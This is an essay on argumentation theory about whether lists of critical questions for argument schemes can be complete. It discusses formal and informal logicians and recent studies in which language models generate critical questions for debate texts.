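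To prove an argument valid, a logician only has to find one valid form that it fits. "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" is valid because it fits the form "all F are G; a is F; so a is G". But it also fits the form "p; q; so r", which is invalid because any two premises and any conclusion fit it. So fitting an invalid form doesn't make an argument invalid. To prove an argument invalid, the logician would have to show that it fits no valid form, including forms that nobody has yet described. This is easy only if the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

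As García Duque (2011), in *¿Hay instancias válidas de la falacia de afirmación del consecuente?*, explains, Massey applied this to the textbook fallacies. He claimed that no theory lies behind their standard treatment, but accepted that formal fallacies looked like a counterexample, since logical theory itself forbids their patterns. He therefore set out to show that even these patterns have valid instances, and chose the fallacy of affirming the consequent, "if p then q; q; so p". Here is an argument of that kind:

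- If some of the museum's statues are forged, all of them are.
- All of the museum's statues are forged.
- So some of the museum's statues are forged.

This argument is valid for any museum that has statues, because the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. A critic would be wrong to reject it because of its pattern.

Several philosophers think Massey asked for too much. Botting, in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, agrees that "this has an invalid form, therefore it is invalid" isn't deductively valid, but says it can still be a good argument, in that an invalid form is a defeasible reason to think an argument is invalid. Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, denies that showing validity differs from showing invalidity in the way Massey claimed. He thinks people can justify either verdict to a greater or lesser degree, and that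 both justifications rest on formally invalid arguments. This is plausible for everyday speech, because someone first has to decide which form best represents what the speaker said, and that decision is open to challenge in either case.

In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, the philosopher Trudy Govier points to a more basic problem. Massey approached fallacies as a formal logician, for whom an argument is bad only if it is formally invalid. A non-formal approach has since become standard. The hiker's argument about the bear tracks is formally invalid but reasonable. A critic of a defeasible argument therefore doesn't need the proof that Massey says is unavailable.

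Massey's point also fits defeasible arguments badly because the difficulty is reversed. Finding one valid form proves that a deductive argument is good, while proving that it is bad means searching through every form. A critic can defeat a defeasible argument with one successful challenge, such as showing that a set of tracks was forged, and the proponent can never finish checking for such challenges. Massey does show that a failed test can be misleading, so a critic's "no" to a question on the list may not be fatal to the argument, but this doesn't show that the list has gaps.

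The weakest of the four arguments is De Morgan's remark, which is about how people arrive at errors. There may well be no limit to the ways someone can come to believe a false premise, from misreading a label to trusting a lying witness, but the question "Is the premise true?" covers them all because the premise is false in every case. The remark counts against a list that tries to name every cause of error, much as the qualification problem does, but it has little force against a list of the parts of an argument that can fail.

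### Answers that need answers of their own

Ralph Johnson, one of the founders of informal logic, argued in *Manifest Rationality* (2000) that an arguer has to do more than give reasons for a conclusion. She also has a duty to deal with objections and rival positions, which Johnson calls the dialectical tier of an argument. Govier discussed an earlier version of this view in *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999) and worried that it leads to an infinite regress:

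1. A complete argument includes answers to the objections against it.
2. An answer to an objection is itself an argument.
3. So a complete answer includes answers to the objections against it, and this goes on without end.

If an exhaustive list had to contain every challenge that could come up as the argument continues, no finite list would be exhaustive. In the case of the Greek statue, suppose a critic asks all six questions about the geologist, and the proponent answers each by citing a different expert. The critic can then ask the same six questions about each new expert, which makes 36. If the proponent answers those in the same way, the next round has 216 questions, bringing the total to 258.

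But the critic has used only six questions. He applies the same finite list to every new argument, just as a speaker uses a finite grammar to form any number of sentences. The regress shows that the questioning may never end, but it doesn't show that a question is missing from the list.

The regress is a bigger problem if the answers follow different schemes. The proponent might defend the geologist with an analogy, defend the analogy with a rule and defend the rule by appealing to what most people accept. The critic then needs a good list for each type of argument. Nearly half of the schemes in the compendium have no critical questions, and some everyday arguments have no scheme. The longer the exchange, the more likely it is to reach an argument for which the critic has no list. So the regress counts against exhaustive lists, but only if some arguments already lack a suitable list. A few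 general questions that apply to every argument would avoid this problem.

Johnson requires an arguer to answer only the standard objections, the ones that people commonly raise about the issue. This is a sensible rule for someone writing an essay, who can then ignore far-fetched objections such as those about sea monsters. But it again restricts challenges to typical failures, and an unusual objection may be the correct one. The rule also doesn't stop the regress on its own, because the answers to standard objections can face standard objections of their own. In practice, Godden and Walton's rule about the burden of proof would usually end the exchange long before the 258th question, because one side would have nothing to add.

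### Flaws that nobody asks about

All of this assumes that an argument can have a flaw that nobody has asked about. That is less obvious on Walton and colleagues' account, where an argument succeeds unless somebody asks a critical question that the proponent can't answer.

Lumer rejects this definition of success. He holds that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether anyone asked the right question, or on any dialogue at all. People examine arguments in private and read arguments by authors who are long dead, where there is no respondent and no burden of proof to shift. He also compares a simple-minded listener who accepts nearly everything with a clever one who accepts nearly nothing. If success in dialogue determined an argument's quality, the same bad argument would be good with the first listener and bad with the second.

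Lumer says that a mistake a critic finds in an argument was there before the critic spoke. On his account, an uncertain argument also includes the claim that the available information doesn't support a better or equally good case for an incompatible conclusion. Suppose the patient with the painful knee has long known about his ulcer and has read that people with ulcers shouldn't take ibuprofen, but has never connected the two facts. Then June's argument for taking ibuprofen was bad for him from the start. New information is a slightly different case. If he first reads the warning next week, her argument may be acceptable today but no longer usable then. The change would come from his new information, which he could get from a leaflet without asking June anything.

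Dove replies that the other party doesn't have to be real. Plato can't answer questions any more, but a reader can work out whether someone who held Plato's views could answer them. A person reasoning alone can also play both parts.

Lumer agrees that people can do this but says they seldom need to. In his example, a reader objects that one of Plato's proposals has harmful side effects of a kind unknown in Plato's time. An imagined Plato would have no answer. But the correctness of the objection depends on whether the side effects exist and how bad they are, and a modern reader may be able to judge that better than Plato could.

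Lumer's position is stronger, because Dove's suggestion depends on how much the imagined partner knows. If the partner would raise every sound objection, "it would survive his questions" just means that the argument has no flaws. But a partner who knew only the three printed questions for position to know might be satisfied with the first passer-by's directions and never think of asking a second passer-by. Lumer still sees a use for real critics, who can supply information the arguer lacks and point out mistakes she has missed.

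## Attempts to construct a complete list

The arguments against exhaustive lists don't rule out a list whose questions are general enough to cover flaws nobody has thought of. Several theorists have tried to write such a list, or at least to show what one could be derived from. They don't all mean the same thing by "complete".

### Seven questions for any argument

*Schemes, critical questions, and complete argument evaluation* (Yu and Zenker, 2020) is the most explicit attempt to construct a complete list of critical questions. If evaluating an argument completely means asking every relevant critical question, theorists need a way to know when they have asked them all, and Yu and Zenker think theorists don't have one.

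Yu and Zenker's solution is to describe arguments more abstractly than a scheme does. For example, someone might argue that Mary is the murderer because Harry says so and Harry is in a position to know. Replacing Harry, Mary and the murder with variables gives the scheme "argument from position to know". Yu and Zenker remove the subject matter too, which leaves "premise; if premise, then conclusion; so conclusion". They take this to be the structure of any argument. A list that tests each part of it should also work for arguments that fit no catalogued scheme, such as Groarke's appeal to human fallibility.

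They identify the parts with the help of a model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. One of its standard examples is about a man called Petersen:

- Data: Petersen is a Swede.
- Warrant, which licenses the step from the data to the claim: a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.
- Backing, which supports the warrant: the proportion of Roman Catholics among Swedes is minute.
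- Claim: Petersen is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.

A speaker may state the data, the warrant, the backing or any combination of them, so the same argument can take seven forms. Yu and Zenker distinguish five things that a critic might attack: the data, the claim, the warrant, the conditional "if the data, then the claim", and a second conditional, "if the warrant, then the first conditional". They then reduce these to the data, the step from the data to the claim, and the claim itself. Breaking these three down further gives seven questions, each with rules about when to stop.

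| Question | If yes, or if the answer is clear | If no | If there is no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the data correct? | Continue | Stop, negative | Stop, negative |
| 2.1. Which category does the speaker mean to put the subject in? | Continue | – | Stop, negative |
| 2.2. What is the content of the relation "data, therefore claim"? | Continue | – | Stop, negative |
| 2.3. Does the relation between that category and what the claim ascribes to the subject hold necessarily? | Stop, positive | Continue | Continue |
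| 2.4. Does the subject belong to an exception class of that category? | Stop, negative | Stop, positive | Continue |
| 3.1. Can anyone offer further relevant data? | Add them and return to 1 | Continue | Stop, negative |
| 3.2. Are there other arguments against the claim? | Weigh the arguments for and against | Stop, positive | No rule |

Suppose someone evaluates the argument about Petersen. His passport shows he is a Swede, so she gets past question 1. The category is Swedes, and the relation is that Swedes are hardly ever Roman Catholics. A few Swedes are Catholics, so the relation doesn't hold necessarily, and she goes on to question 2.4.

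If she knows that Petersen's parents came from Poland, she may put him in an exception class, Swedes from Polish families, and the argument fails. If she is sure that he belongs to no exception class, the argument passes. If she knows nothing about his family, she has to ask for further data.

If she then learns that Petersen went to a Jesuit school, she adds this to the data and starts again. The category is now Swedes who went to Jesuit schools, and she must say how belonging to it bears on being a Catholic. If nobody knows how many of them are Catholics, she has no clear answer to question 2.2 and must reject the argument. This seems right, because the figure for Swedes in general is no longer a good guide to Petersen. It also means that a single new fact can defeat a good argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

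If there are no further data, the evaluator reaches question 3.2. A neighbour might report seeing Petersen at Mass every Sunday. That is an argument against the claim, and the evaluator has to weigh it against the rarity of Swedish Catholics.

### An early exit

However, the evaluator may never hear from the neighbour, because a clear "no" to question 2.4 ends the process with a positive verdict before she asks about further data or counter-arguments.

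How much this matters depends on what an exception class is. On a narrow reading, exception classes are recognised groups, such as the children of Catholic immigrants. The evaluator can then rule them all out with some confidence and accept the argument without hearing from the neighbour. On a broad reading, an exception class is any group of Swedes to which the warrant doesn't apply, including Swedes who attend Mass every Sunday and Swedes who are Roman Catholics. A clear "no" is then safe, but she could give one only if she already knew that Petersen wasn't a Catholic, in which case she wouldn't need the argument.

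So the narrow reading makes the list incomplete, and the broad one makes the exit almost useless. An easy repair would be to continue to question 3.1 after a "no" as well. Evaluations would take longer, but they would not skip counter-arguments merely because the argument had no recognised exceptions.

Even with that repair, the list is complete only because some of its questions are open. "Can anyone offer further relevant data?" covers every fact about Petersen that anyone might discover, and "Are there other arguments against the claim?" covers every remaining reason to think he is a Catholic. An evaluator who isn't sure whether further data exist must reject the argument, which is very strict for everyday purposes. If she isn't sure whether there are other counter-arguments, the rules don't determine a verdict, although someone with no neighbour to consult must usually be in this position.

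Pyon and Ri (2022) explain in *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that questions of this sort also favour the critic. Their example is whether a person has other goals that should take priority over the one an argument appeals to. The critic can prove that there is such a goal by naming one. The proponent can show that this goal doesn't matter, but that doesn't rule out others.

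Pyon and Ri recommend replacing "Are there any other goals?" with a question about a particular goal, which both sides can argue about on equal terms. They also describe a common tactic for answering the open question, in which the proponent lists the possibilities and rules out each in turn. The specific question is fairer to the proponent, but a critic can ask it only after thinking of the goal. The proponent's list is also limited to the possibilities she has thought of, so neither approach offers a way to be both specific and exhaustive.

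Yu and Zenker claim only that their list is "arguably both complete and applicable", and they have tried it on just a few examples. They leave it to future research to connect the seven questions with individual schemes, which would bring an exhaustive list of specific questions closer. For expert opinion, someone would still have to list the classes of exceptions, such as experts with a financial interest and experts who never looked at the evidence. If McCarthy is right that people can always think of another reason a rowboat might fail to cross a river, this list of exceptions can't be finished either.

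### Eight types of question

Lumer built his typology by sorting the questions in the 2008 compendium into six types and then looking for meaningful types that were missing. He found two, one about the truth of the conclusion and one about the justification for the inference. The table applies all eight types to the example of a passer-by who says that the town hall is on the left.

| Type | General form | Applied to the directions |
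|---|---|---|
| Premise truth | Is the premise true? | Does the passer-by know the area? |
| Premise justification | How is the premise justified? | What shows that she knows the area? |
| Missing premise | What must one add to make the argument conclusive? | How often are local people right about directions? |
| Conclusiveness truth | Does the conclusion follow? | Do the premises make "left" probable? |
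| Conclusiveness justification | Why does the conclusion follow? | What principle leads from her word to a probability? |
| Undercutter | Do any facts break the link in this case? | Is she playing a joke on tourists? |
| Thesis truth | Is the conclusion true? | Does the visitor already believe that it is on the right? |
| Rebuttal | Are there reasons to think the conclusion false? | Does a street map show it on the right? |

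Five of Lumer's eight types come from asking whether an argument's premises, inference and conclusion are correct and how each is justified. This would give six questions, but Lumer leaves out the justification of the conclusion because the argument itself is the arguer's answer to that. The other three types are special cases. Asking for a missing premise follows up doubts about the inference, and asking for rebuttals tests the conclusion. Undercutter questions test the premise that there is no better information, which speakers hardly ever state.

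Lumer divides an argument into nearly the same parts as Yu and Zenker do. This agreement is some evidence that the division is right, since Lumer reached it by tidying up a large collection of real questions, while Yu and Zenker reached it by abstraction. It isn't strong evidence, because it's unsurprising that arguments consist of premises, inferences and conclusions.

Lumer counts only eight questions in the compendium about whether the conclusion follows. Even those surprise him, because he thinks a scheme that needs such a question has failed at its main task. The compendium has no questions about why the conclusion follows, and he considers this one of the most basic faults in Walton's approach.

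Lumer also thinks that critics put most of the questions to the wrong person. The passer-by has already said that the town hall is on the left, so the visitor gains little by asking her whether that is true. He should put such questions to himself and, if he finds that something is false, say so and give his reasons. He needs to ask her for a justification only when he can't tell. If she has none, he can't use her argument, but it may still be a good argument for someone who knows more about the town. On Walton's account, her argument would default.

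### Conditions that are enough for acceptance

A list of eight types still only gives ways to find fault, and someone who finds none may not have looked hard enough. Lumer instead proposes starting with conditions that are sufficient for accepting a conclusion, then checking whether the argument meets them.

For uncertain arguments he relies on a principle about probability. Let d be a person's database, that is, everything the person has to go on. A statement about how probable something is, given d, is true if three conditions hold:

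1. The statement follows from elements of d by the rules of probability.
2. Nothing in d gives a stronger justification for this statement, or for one incompatible with it.
3. The database is rational, which means that it is consistent and contains the justifications for whatever in it can have one.

Lumer uses the principle to rebuild argument from position to know. With the details of the town hall filled in, his version goes like this:

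- The passer-by is in a position to know where things are in this town.
- She is honest and reliable.
- She says that the town hall is on the left.
- When an honest person makes a claim within her competence, it is true in about 95 percent of cases.
- The visitor has no better relevant information about her or about the town hall.
- So it is 95 percent probable that the town hall is on the left.

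The 95 percent figure is only an illustration. The original scheme's conclusion was that the town hall is on the left, which can be false even if the premises are true. The new conclusion is about how probable that is given the visitor's information, and he should accept it if all five premises are true.

When a second passer-by speaks, the fifth premise is no longer true, so the visitor has to do a new calculation. Suppose he had no idea beforehand whether to go left or right, and that both passers-by are right 95 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the second one also says "left", the probability that the town hall is on the left becomes

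(0.95 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.997.

If she says "right", it becomes

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5,

and the visitor is back where he started. If the second passer-by is right only 80 percent of the time and says "right", "left" still has a probability of about 83 percent. Real cases are seldom this tidy. Lumer himself remarks that when two sources conflict, the evidence often supports no conclusion or only a middling probability.

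His version is complete in the sense that good answers are enough, whereas Godden and Walton deny that this is true of the usual critical questions. But his version requires the visitor to have a statistic that hardly anyone has, and it must fit the visitor's situation. The figure for honest people in general may not hold for honest people giving directions in a town with two town halls. If the visitor has the more specific figure, the fifth premise requires him to use it.

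The fifth premise also covers most of the possible challenges, since it applies to second opinions, jokes at the expense of tourists, street maps and anything else the visitor knows that bears on the question. Because it is limited to what he knows, it is easier to check than Yu and Zenker's question about what further data anyone could offer. Even so, people don't always see what their own information implies. The patient who knew about his ulcer and the dangers of ibuprofen, but had never connected the two, would have said sincerely that he had no better information.

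### Check the premises

Becker argues in his posthumous essay *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions* that premises can replace critical questions altogether. He says that some critical questions are rules for any sensible conversation, such as the rule that people should clarify vague expressions, and that the rest are implicit premises. On his view, any argument becomes deductively valid once someone writes out all its premises and qualifies its conclusion properly, so the opponent only has to check the premises.

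It is easy to make an appeal to expert opinion valid by adding the premise "if the expert says so, it is true", but that premise is usually false. Becker wants the added premises to be acceptable as well as sufficient. He would also add a premise that the conclusion is reliable enough to act on, given the stakes. He says one of Toulmin's arguments might be strong enough for choosing a topic of small talk but not for issuing a passport. Adding this premise addresses one of Blair's reasons for doubting that lists can be perfect, because the confidence a person needs becomes part of the argument and can be challenged.

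Becker also proposes testing whether a scheme's critical questions are complete by comparing them with reconstructions of the argument that state every premise. If a reconstruction contains a premise that no question tests, a question is missing. This test would have revealed the gap in the list for the position-to-know scheme, because any decent reconstruction needs a premise about conflicting sources.

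The test is a very good way to find gaps, but it can't prove that there are none. Becker points out that a mathematical proof has a unique full reconstruction, whereas reconstructing an everyday argument is a matter of interpretation, and the number of possible reconstructions "may be indefinite, perhaps infinite". So a list could pass fifty comparisons and fail the next one. He doesn't recommend full reconstructions in live discussion, because they take too long. A debater who recognises a scheme can immediately recall a few memorised questions, and Becker thinks this is what schemes and their questions are good for.

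### One question for each premise

A more modest aim is to give each premise of a scheme its own question, as Baumtrog proposes in *Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes* (2021). He thinks that critical questions for human use should help people judge the quality of reasoning by degree. The questions should therefore be open-ended, and each should correspond closely to one premise. He proposes a method for designing the premises and questions together, so that the premises introduce the relevant considerations and the questions help people scrutinise them.

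When an argument relies on an expert's opinion, the answer to "How honest has she been about matters like this?" can strengthen or weaken the argument by degrees, whereas "Is she honest?" calls for a yes or no. The first question fits Blair's observation that conditions can hold to a degree. Yu and Zenker's procedure cannot use a graded answer, because each of its yes-or-no questions must produce a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer.

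Pairing makes completeness easy to check, because someone can go through the premises and see whether each has a question. But a list that is complete in this sense still omits whatever the scheme omits. If the scheme for position to know has no premise about other sources, every premise can have a question and the visitor still won't think to ask a second passer-by. Avoiding such omissions depends on the part of Baumtrog's method that concerns the premises.

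Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, argues that tying critical questions to schemes has held back research on both. He objects to the theoretical assumptions behind the idea that a scheme can supply the questions for evaluating an argument, and says the approach works badly when people use it to analyze real arguments. He sketches an alternative theory in which critical questions get their function from the course of a discussion and don't need schemes.

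Hernández's proposal has some merit. June's advice about ibuprofen fits both expert opinion and practical reasoning, and the patient's chance of thinking about his ulcer shouldn't depend on which label he picks. A critic who takes his questions from the discussion doesn't have to pick one. But if Hernández is right that a scheme doesn't determine which questions are relevant, there is no complete list for expert opinion, and his proposal drops the demand for one instead of meeting it.

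Nussbaum, Dove and Putney propose another general framework, for use in classrooms, in *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions*. They call it "(mostly) comprehensive", a qualification consistent with Dove's earlier doubts that a theory behind the lists would make them complete.

### Questions from a formal model of action

Researchers in artificial intelligence want a definite set of questions for a different reason: the questions a program may ask have to be specified exactly. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, who work on computational argumentation at Liverpool, have developed the most thorough set for arguments about what to do. It goes back to *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, which they wrote with McBurney and which builds on Walton's account of practical reasoning. The paper treats a proposal to act as a presumptive justification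 that others can test with critical questions.

Their scheme has more parts than Walton's: in the current circumstances R, someone should perform action A, which will lead to new circumstances S, achieve goal G and promote value V. In this form, June's advice is that because the patient's knee hurts (R), he should take ibuprofen (A), which will stop the pain (S), let him walk to work (G) and make him more comfortable (V).

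Atkinson and Bench-Capon give this scheme a formal basis in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*. Their model consists of possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one state to another. Taking action a in the present state q leads to a next state τ(q, a). The next state can also depend on what someone else does. For instance, the patient's plan may succeed only if the pharmacist has the drug in stock and agrees to sell it.

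In a model like this, the proposal makes a series of definite claims, and each gives a critic something to check:

- Is the world really in state q?
- Is action a possible in q?
- Does a lead to the state that the proposer expects?
- Is the goal achieved in that state?
- Does the change promote the value?
- Would another action achieve the goal as well or better?
- Does the change damage some other value?
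- Could another person's choice lead to a different state?

If the model has finitely many states and actions, a program can check every possibility, so the questions about alternatives and side effects, which are open in ordinary life, have definite answers. In the same way, representing each state of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle as three numbers rules out possibilities such as a leaking boat.

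A very small model shows the limits of this sort of completeness. If its designer represents only whether the patient's knee hurts, the model has two states, and taking ibuprofen leads from the bad one to the good one. Asked whether the action damages any other value, the program checks the whole model and correctly answers "no". If the designer also represents whether the patient's stomach is bleeding, the model has four states, and for a patient with an ulcer the drug leads to one in which the knee is fine but the stomach is bleeding. The answer to the same question is now "yes".

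The list included the question about side effects both times. In the smaller model, the answer was right about the model but wrong about the patient, and no check inside the model could have revealed the error.

Later work on the approach supports the same conclusion. In *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon stress that the form a critique can take depends crucially on the semantic model underlying the scheme. Nearly a decade after the first version, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extended the model to represent goals properly. The benefits they mention include a more satisfactory representation of certain critical questions and the ability to record disagreements between people about what would count as achieving a goal or promoting a value.

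Oren's *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning* also includes obligations, prohibitions and permissions, so someone can object that the patient promised his surgeon to stay off painkillers before an operation. Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Representing Abductive Practical Reasoning as an Action-Based Alternating Transition System* adapts the scheme to reason backwards from a person's situation to the actions and motives that may have led there.

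None of this makes the approach a failure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide practical reasoning into three stages. The agent first decides how to represent the problem, then settles what situation it is in, and finally chooses an action and submits it to critique. It makes sense to agree on the model before arguing within it, but someone has to notice during the first stage that stomachs matter, and a list of questions about states and actions won't prompt them to.

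### Places and particular flaws

These attempts conflict less with the case against exhaustive lists than they seem to. A list can cover every flaw either by naming each one or by providing a category for it. A short list can provide the categories, because any flaw in an argument belongs to the premises, the inference or the conclusion, or to more than one of these. A list that named every flaw would be endless if everyday exceptions are endless.

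The difference shows up when the general lists meet flaws from the earlier examples:

| Flaw | Place among the seven questions | Place among the eight types |
|---|---|---|
| The geologist never said that a forger couldn't have made the statue | Question 1, the data | Premise truth |
| A laboratory can produce the same change in the stone | Question 2.4, exception classes | Undercutter |
| A letter in the statue's papers has a postcode from the wrong decade | Question 3.2, other arguments against the claim | Rebuttal |
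| The patient has a stomach ulcer | Question 2.4, exception classes | Undercutter, and arguably also a rebuttal |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, one could treat the laboratory result as further data under question 3.1. But every flaw fits under a question, including the postcode, which didn't fit any of the six questions for expert opinion.

If an argument can fail in infinitely many ways, a finite list of questions can cover them all only if at least one question is open, meaning it covers infinitely many of them. In Yu and Zenker's list, the questions about exception classes, further data and other arguments are open. In Lumer's reconstruction, the premise that there is no better information serves the same purpose, as does the instruction in Becker's to check premises that someone must first think of. Atkinson and Bench-Capon can avoid open questions only in a model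 where an argument can fail in a limited number of ways.

Like McCarthy's catch-all question, these open questions give a critic little help in finding an objection, but they are more useful once he has one. If the museum's critic knows about the postcode, question 3.2 lets him mention it, so a debate might keep such a question as a last resort.

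## What human annotators and language models ask beyond the standard questions

How often a critic needs a question that isn't on the list is partly an empirical matter. Since 2024, natural language processing researchers have collected thousands of critical questions about real arguments, some built from Walton's lists and others written by language models. They wanted tools that help people resist misinformation, but comparing the two kinds of question comes close to testing whether the lists are complete.

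### Template questions and model questions

For *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) took 21 short speeches from American presidential debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*, in which earlier researchers had labelled 60 arguments with Walton's schemes. Annotators filled the slots of each scheme with what the speaker had said, which turned the scheme's critical questions into questions about that argument. For example, Donald Trump said that people were pouring into the country and that Americans were losing their jobs. Under the label "argument from cause to effect", one question is how strong the generalisation is that people lose their jobs when others pour in. The annotators dropped nine arguments because they couldn't see how the scheme label applied, which left 51 arguments with 129 template questions.

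Calvo Figueras and Agerri then had two language models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, list critical questions for the same speeches. The models produced 495, which went through three checks:

1. Is the question relevant to the speech? 308 questions passed.
2. Which argument is it about, and does one of that argument's template questions probe the same weakness?
3. If no template question does, could the answer make the argument less acceptable?

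The final set had 207 valid pairs of a question and an argument. In 155 of them, about three quarters, no template question covered the same point.

The two sets also differed in what they asked about:

| The question asks about | Template questions | Valid model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| The relation between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definitions | 0 | 34 |
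| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| The source | 14 | 6 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Other matters | 6 | 20 |

The clearest gap in the template questions is in definitions. A speaker on *Moral Maze* argued that money hadn't flowed into industry because a certain form of capitalism "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses". One model generated a question about how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses", which no template question covered. A single general question about unclear terms would cover all 34 cases.

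Most of the other unmatched questions are of kinds that the templates also include. For example, the templates often ask about evidence, but only 17 of the models' 55 evidence questions matched one. The rest asked for evidence of something else the speaker had said. Some of them might have matched a template from a different scheme, since the comparison used only the list for the scheme that annotators had assigned. So the figure of three quarters means that a critic limited to the questions for an argument's assigned scheme would have to leave out many reasonable ones, not that Walton's lists miss three quarters of the possible kinds of flaw.

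The models also missed many of the template questions, since at most 52 of the 129 had a counterpart in the models' output. The models seldom generated questions about exceptions, the category that includes the undercutters in the earlier examples. Calvo Figueras and Agerri conclude that the two methods complement each other.

Their relevance check also removed some of the questions that matter most for completeness. It rejected 66 for being too general, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?", an open question of the kind an exhaustive list needs. It rejected another 50 for introducing a concept that the speaker hadn't mentioned. If June had talked only about knees and ibuprofen, a question about stomach ulcers could have failed for that reason. The rule excludes irrelevant topics and a model's own biases, but also unexpected objections.

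The validity test is also lenient because a question passes if its answer *could* weaken the argument, even when the true answer is satisfactory. The 155 unmatched pairs are therefore reasonable things to ask, but nobody knows how many would have exposed a real flaw. Calvo Figueras and Agerri didn't apply the test to the template questions because they assumed these were valid.

### A benchmark of five thousand questions

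The same researchers later built a much larger collection. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) gathered 220 texts from political debates, Reddit and a public consultation on airline rules. They again filled in Walton's templates and had a newer model, Llama 3, write further questions, which gave 4,976 in total. Journalists and fact-checkers then sorted them into three groups:

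- Useful: the answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text (61 percent).
- Unhelpful: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments (23 percent).
- Invalid: the question can't challenge them, for instance because it misreads the text or would fit any text (16 percent).

These percentages combine template and model questions, so they don't show how many of Walton's questions were useful. The annotators' judgements also varied. After three rounds of improving the guidelines, their agreement was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

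The scoring method also gives evidence of how complete the collection is. To grade a new question, Calvo Figueras and Agerri look for a question in the collection that asks for the same information and copy its label. At first, about 35 percent of new questions had no match under their best methods. Most of these weren't useful, but some were. The researchers then added 1,326 questions from a competition, which raised the average to about 69 questions per text, and the method still missed around 5 percent of the useful questions. By this measure, even a list written for one particular text and ten times as long as any of Walton's was slightly incomplete.

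Eleven language models also took the test, writing three questions for each of 34 texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 57 percent of its questions judged useful across three scoring methods, and the weakest model had 42 percent. All eleven date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, asking either how the speaker addresses some related matter or what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude also asked for evidence repeatedly, but was better at choosing which claim to ask about. So a model that isn't given a list of questions may in effect still use a short list of its own.

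These findings don't measure how often a decisive flaw goes unnoticed, because the annotators judged questions one at a time. Measuring that would require first establishing what is wrong with each text, then checking whether any question leads to it. The speakers also had no reason to avoid the weaknesses that Walton's questions cover, whereas a debater who knew the permitted questions could design an argument to evade them.

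### Whether the templates help a model

The competition was a shared task, in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. Each system had to write three questions for each of the 34 test texts, and its score was the percentage judged useful. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues report in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (2025) that thirteen teams submitted results. The winners scored 67.6%, while two simple baselines scored 52.9% and 44.1%.

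*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. One copy of GPT-4o wrote eight candidate questions, four with the relevant schemes and their critical questions in the prompt and four without. A second copy picked the best three, and its prompt told it to treat repetition among the candidates as a sign that a question was important.

Automatic scoring had given this system only 50 percent, because many of its questions matched nothing in the collection. People then graded the unmatched questions by hand. The two scores imply that about 18 of the system's 69 useful questions had no match among the roughly 24 reference questions for each text, even though those included Walton's. Some of the 18 may only have been unusual wordings of reference questions, since the automatic method compares questions by a numerical similarity score. Still, the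 result agrees with the earlier finding that good questions keep turning up outside the lists researchers compile.

Favero and colleagues also tested the effect of the templates directly, using two smaller models:

| What the questioner received | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| Each scheme in a separate prompt | 51.6% |
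| One prompt with schemes and one without | 62.4% |

On their own, the templates didn't help, and holding the model to one scheme at a time made its questions worse. Merging the questions from a prompt with schemes and a prompt without them worked best, though part of that gain may have come from giving the judge more candidates. Favero and colleagues add that 81 percent of the chosen questions came from the prompt with schemes. That figure may overstate the templates' value, because the judge's own prompt also included the schemes and could have led it to prefer questions that resembled them.

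Three of the top four teams said that schemes improved their systems, while two others saw too little benefit to keep them. One of those two, Webis, noticed that its questions became rigid and formulaic with schemes. The second- and fourth-placed teams, which both relied on schemes, produced the least varied questions. Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and diversity.

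The loss of variety could be more serious for a critic looking for a hidden flaw than the scores reflect. The shared task grades each question separately, so three safe requests for evidence earn full marks, and an unusual question that exposes the one fatal weakness counts no more than any other useful question.

Choosing useful questions was harder for the models than generating them. Favero and colleagues used a small model as judge, and 59.3 percent of the questions it selected were useful, compared with 55.9 percent for a random choice and 93.5 percent for a procedure that had access to the labels. Another team had two models debate whether a question was useful and a third decide. This did worse than asking a single model, because the debaters lost track of their positions and tried to assess all ten candidates at once.

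### Sorting real arguments into schemes

In all these experiments, people had already decided which scheme each argument followed. A debate with a closed list would need someone to make that decision for every argument, which is often difficult.

Some arguments fit none of the available schemes. According to *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), Walton found that 37.1 percent of a collection of political arguments matched none of the fourteen schemes he had chosen, so he created new ones. Another team started with five schemes and had to add two. Walton's figure would presumably have been much lower if he had used all sixty or so schemes.

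The most thorough study of this kind, by Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020), started from 505 inferences in the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, each a place where one statement supports another. Two trained annotators classified the inferences by Walton's schemes, and an inference kept the label "Default Inference" if nobody could specify a scheme. *Annotating Argument Schemes*, which Walton co-wrote, warns that the known schemes "should not be regarded as complete or immutable".

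The same debate was also labelled using Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments, which starts from a few theoretical distinctions and aims to cover every possible argument. A typology like this could give every argument a label, but the list of questions for a label could still be incomplete.

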